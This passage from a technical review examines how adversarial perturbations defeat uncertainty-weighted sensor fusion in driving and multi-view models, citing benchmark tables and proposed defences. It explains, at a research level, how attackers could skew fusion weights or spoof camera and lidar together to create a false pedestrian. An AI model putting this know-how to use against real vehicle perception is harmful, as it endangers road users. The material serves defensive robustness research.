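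UNO is easier to attack by raising uncertainty than by lowering it. Because it uses the smallest ratio, an attacker who wants it to discount the camera needs to raise only one of the uncertainty measures, whereas one who wants to hide fog has to keep all of them low. The average also covers the whole image, so a perturbation that makes the network less certain about the sky and the road surface also softens its prediction for a pedestrian.

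Tian and colleagues tested UNO in a driving and flight simulator with fog, frost, snow and several kinds of noise, some of them absent from the training data, but did not test it against an attacker. They report a 28% relative improvement in segmentation quality over leading fusion methods, and 11% over their own strong baselines. Uncertainty from dropout did no better than the entropy of a single pass, so the final system uses the entropy and a measure from a small extra network.

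### CRUISE's bounded weights

A more recent system comes from Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, who combined camera, lidar and radar. It measures how far each part of a sensor's feature map, the internal description its network computes, lies from the closest stored training example. A vision-language model then refines these distances into a map of unreliable regions and a single uncertainty score $Q_m$ between 0 and 1 for each sensor $m$. The weights are

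$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\nu Q_m} + \gamma V}{\sum_k \big(e^{-\nu Q_k} + \gamma V\big)}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the scores across the sensors. The published settings are $\nu = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

Because $Q_m$ stays between 0 and 1, the exponential part can differ between two sensors by a factor of at most $e$, about 2.7. The variance term adds the same amount to every sensor, which reduces the largest possible ratio between weights to about 2.3. With two sensors, an attacker who fully controls both scores can give the camera a share between 30% and 70%. With three, the range is roughly 18% to 54%, while inverse-variance weighting has no such bounds.

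However, CRUISE applies the weights to feature maps rather than probabilities, and feature values have no fixed range. If the attacked camera's features are ten times larger than the lidar's, a bounded weight does little to limit their influence. CRUISE also multiplies each region of the features by one minus its value in the map of unreliable regions. An attacker who raises that value where the image shows a pedestrian could remove most of the camera's information about the pedestrian, whatever the camera's overall weight.

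In this system, adding only the weighting step raised average precision, a standard score for object detectors, from 61.3% to 66.4% on recordings from the aiMotive driving dataset with simulated sensor faults. The faults were motion blur, wrong exposure and lidar noise, not adversarial perturbations. An attacker could presumably lower $Q_m$ by moving the features closer to a stored example, much as small perturbations moved images towards the class centroids of DUQ.

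### Attacking one stream of an ordinary fusion model

Fusion models can fail under attack even when they use no uncertainty estimates, so experiments on uncertainty-weighted fusion need a baseline without them. *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2022) reports such a baseline, with only one of three inputs perturbed. For object detection on KITTI, a dataset recorded from a car, the inputs were the camera image, a depth map from the lidar, and a depth map computed from a pair of stereo cameras. The attack used ten steps of PGD with an $L_\infty$ budget of 16/256. The table gives the average precision for cars.

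| Fusion method | Clean | Camera image attacked | Lidar depth attacked | Stereo depth attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joined features | 93.5% | 14.3% | 1.6% | 3.6% |
| Averaged features | 93.6% | 12.6% | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Learned gate, trained on attacks | 89.4% | 57.2% | 46.5% | 41.6% |
| Odd-one-out fusion | 90.6% | 85.1% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| Trained without the attacked input | – | 90.4% | 93.2% | 92.8% |

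Having two clean inputs out of three did not protect ordinary fusion. Averaging gives each input a fixed weight of one third, but this limits an attacked input's influence only if the values being averaged are bounded. Probabilities are bounded, so if two sensors each gave 0.9 and the attacked one gave 0, the average would still be 0.6. But Yang and colleagues averaged internal features, and in a test on recognising actions in kitchen videos they averaged logits. With logits of 2.2, 2.2 and −20, the average is −5.2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.005. In the kitchen test, accuracy on full actions under averaging fell from 27.6% to 0.0% whichever input they attacked.

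The learned gate is the closest of these methods to uncertainty weighting, because it scales each input's features by a factor that depends on the input. Even after training on attacks, it lost 36% to 53% of its precision, depending on which input was attacked.

Yang and colleagues proposed odd-one-out fusion, which ignores each input's confidence. A small network compares the features from all inputs and estimates the probability that each one is inconsistent with the others. The system then relies mainly on a fusion that leaves out the input judged inconsistent. In their tests, the attacker knew about this defence and attacked the complete system. On KITTI, the network correctly identified which input was under attack, or that none was, in 93.5% to 98.2% of cases.

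This approach needs at least three inputs that overlap in content. With only a camera and a lidar, the system cannot tell which one is wrong when they disagree. The KITTI inputs may also be less independent than the test assumes, since both the camera image and the stereo depth come from cameras. Someone who alters the scene could affect both at once. Yang and colleagues tested only digital attacks on one input at a time, and left physical attacks and attacks on several inputs to future work.

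Perturbations built on a single-input network also transferred to the fusion model, so an attacker does not need to know how the system combines its sensors or what the other sensors detect.

### Attacking one stream of an uncertainty-weighted model

*Reliable Disentanglement Multi-view Learning Against View Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar test on models that do weigh their inputs by uncertainty. The attack perturbed one randomly chosen view of each example, using ten steps of PGD and a budget of 8/255. The table gives accuracy on pictures of faces (PIE), plant leaves and clothing (Fashion) before and after the attack, averaged over five runs. TMC is Han and Zhang's method, ETMC extends it, and ECML and TMNR are later evidential methods. QMF and PDF use other kinds of confidence or uncertainty.

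| Method | Faces | Leaves | Clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TMC | 91.9% → 17.8% | 86.8% → 21.0% | 95.4% → 31.3% |
| ETMC | 93.8% → 40.3% | 98.4% → 73.4% | 96.2% → 74.9% |
| ECML | 93.7% → 41.6% | 94.6% → 54.4% | 95.2% → 18.3% |
| TMNR | 89.7% → 73.7% | 89.3% → 27.9% | 94.3% → 42.6% |
| QMF | 88.8% → 18.8% | 95.2% → 22.8% | 98.8% → 15.6% |
| PDF | 90.9% → 11.3% | 98.0% → 5.9% | 98.9% → 15.3% |
| RDML (their defence) | 97.8% → 89.0% | 97.9% → 87.3% | 99.0% → 91.2% |

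Neither family of existing methods reliably ignored the attacked view. The evidential methods did somewhat better on average than QMF and PDF, but the ranking is uncertain because some results varied widely between runs. TMNR's accuracy on the leaves, for example, had a standard deviation of 32 percentage points.

Wang, Duan and colleagues also plotted ECML's uncertainty on the faces. Ordinary PGD was enough to make it significantly lower than on clean data, when it should have risen as accuracy collapsed. Under Dempster's rule, a view with strong evidence for the wrong class outweighs clean views with less evidence.

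The comparison has no model that fuses the views without weighting, so it cannot show whether uncertainty weights made the damage worse or better. It does show that the weights failed to provide the protection their designers hoped for. Yang and colleagues' ordinary fusion lost even more on KITTI, but with different data, a different task and twice the budget. The budgets may also not be comparable because each view in the uncertainty-weighting experiment is a vector of features, which a single network layer turns into evidence, so a change of 8/255 need not correspond to a change in pixel values.

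The RDML defence first trains the evidence networks on a mixture of clean and attacked views. It then uses the evidence to separate each view's features into reliable and suspicious parts, repairs the suspicious ones, and applies an attention step that reduces the influence of whatever it could not repair. Finally, it applies Dempster's rule. Nearly all of the gain came from cleaning the features. Removing the separation step cut accuracy on the attacked faces from 89.0% to 5.4%, while removing the attention step, which comes closest to reweighting the views by uncertainty, cut it only to 87.8%.

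Simply training the older methods on attacked examples raised ECML's accuracy on the clothing data from 18.3% to 90.7%, but lowered ETMC's accuracy on the face data from 40.3% to 1.5%.

RDML's results need a stronger test. Its formula for separating features includes random noise. If that noise stays on during prediction, a ten-step PGD attack that doesn't average over it may underestimate what an attacker can do, as it can with dropout. The attack also doesn't directly target the evidence or the vacuity.

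An ordinary sensor failure can cause the same problem. *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) compared ways of combining a text model with a model of tabular data. On Reddit posts, losing the text input raised the error rate from 22.7% to 45.0% with both naive and confidence-weighted fusion. Confidence weighting didn't help because the failed channel stayed confident. A gate based on what the paper calls competence reduced the error to 30.9%, close to the 29.4% of the best single input. On a second dataset, the gate gave no improvement when the text failed.

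### Real recordings and physical attacks

In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) tested five fusion models on nuScenes, a set of recordings from real cars. They corrupted either the camera images or the radar points and left the other sensor clean. The camera attacks were blurs and lens distortions. Some imitated physical attacks that other researchers have demonstrated, such as using sound to disturb a camera's image stabiliser. The radar attacks shifted the measured depths, deleted points or added false ones.

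Camera attacks did far more damage than radar attacks. Strong vertical blur cut the average precision of CRN, an object detector, from 0.473 to 0.354, while deleting 70% of the radar points lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.559. (The two experiments report different clean scores.) The same blur multiplied the average error of one of the depth-estimation models by five, while depth errors of 200% in the radar readings raised it by only 13%.

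Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how these models use radar. The detectors usually propose objects from the camera image and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. They multiply those points by learned confidence weights, so doubtful points have little influence. Confidence weighting seems to help against crude corruption of the weaker sensor. It offers less protection when the camera is wrong, because the models use the camera image to decide which radar points matter. The attacks did not try to make false radar points look trustworthy, which is how an attacker would exploit the weights.

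Zhou and colleagues simulated all their attacks on recorded data. The KITTI experiments also used only simulated attacks on recorded data, and Wang, Duan and colleagues used no driving sensors. None of these tests used a physical attack or a perturbation optimised against the fusion weights.

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reviews several physical attacks on ordinary camera-lidar fusion, including 3D-printed objects and lidar spoofing, in which an attacker creates false lidar readings. But researchers seldom test attacks on complete fusion systems. According to *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor attacks on autonomous vehicles, only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation were tested on a system with sensor fusion. *SoK* also notes that vehicles often combine readings over time with Kalman filters, which can correct a brief fault. An attacker would therefore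 have to keep the camera's confidence falsely high over many frames as the viewing angle and light change.

*SoK* (2026), a later review of attacks on vehicle perception, likewise finds that attacks designed to exploit the fusion process are relatively little studied. It proposes one that combines an infrared laser aimed at the camera with lidar spoofing, so that both sensors detect the same non-existent pedestrian. Such an attack would defeat any rule that relies on the sensors disagreeing. Under Dempster's rule, their agreement would also increase the false confidence. With two classes, two sensors that each have 98 units of evidence for the same class would produce a fused total of 4,998 units.
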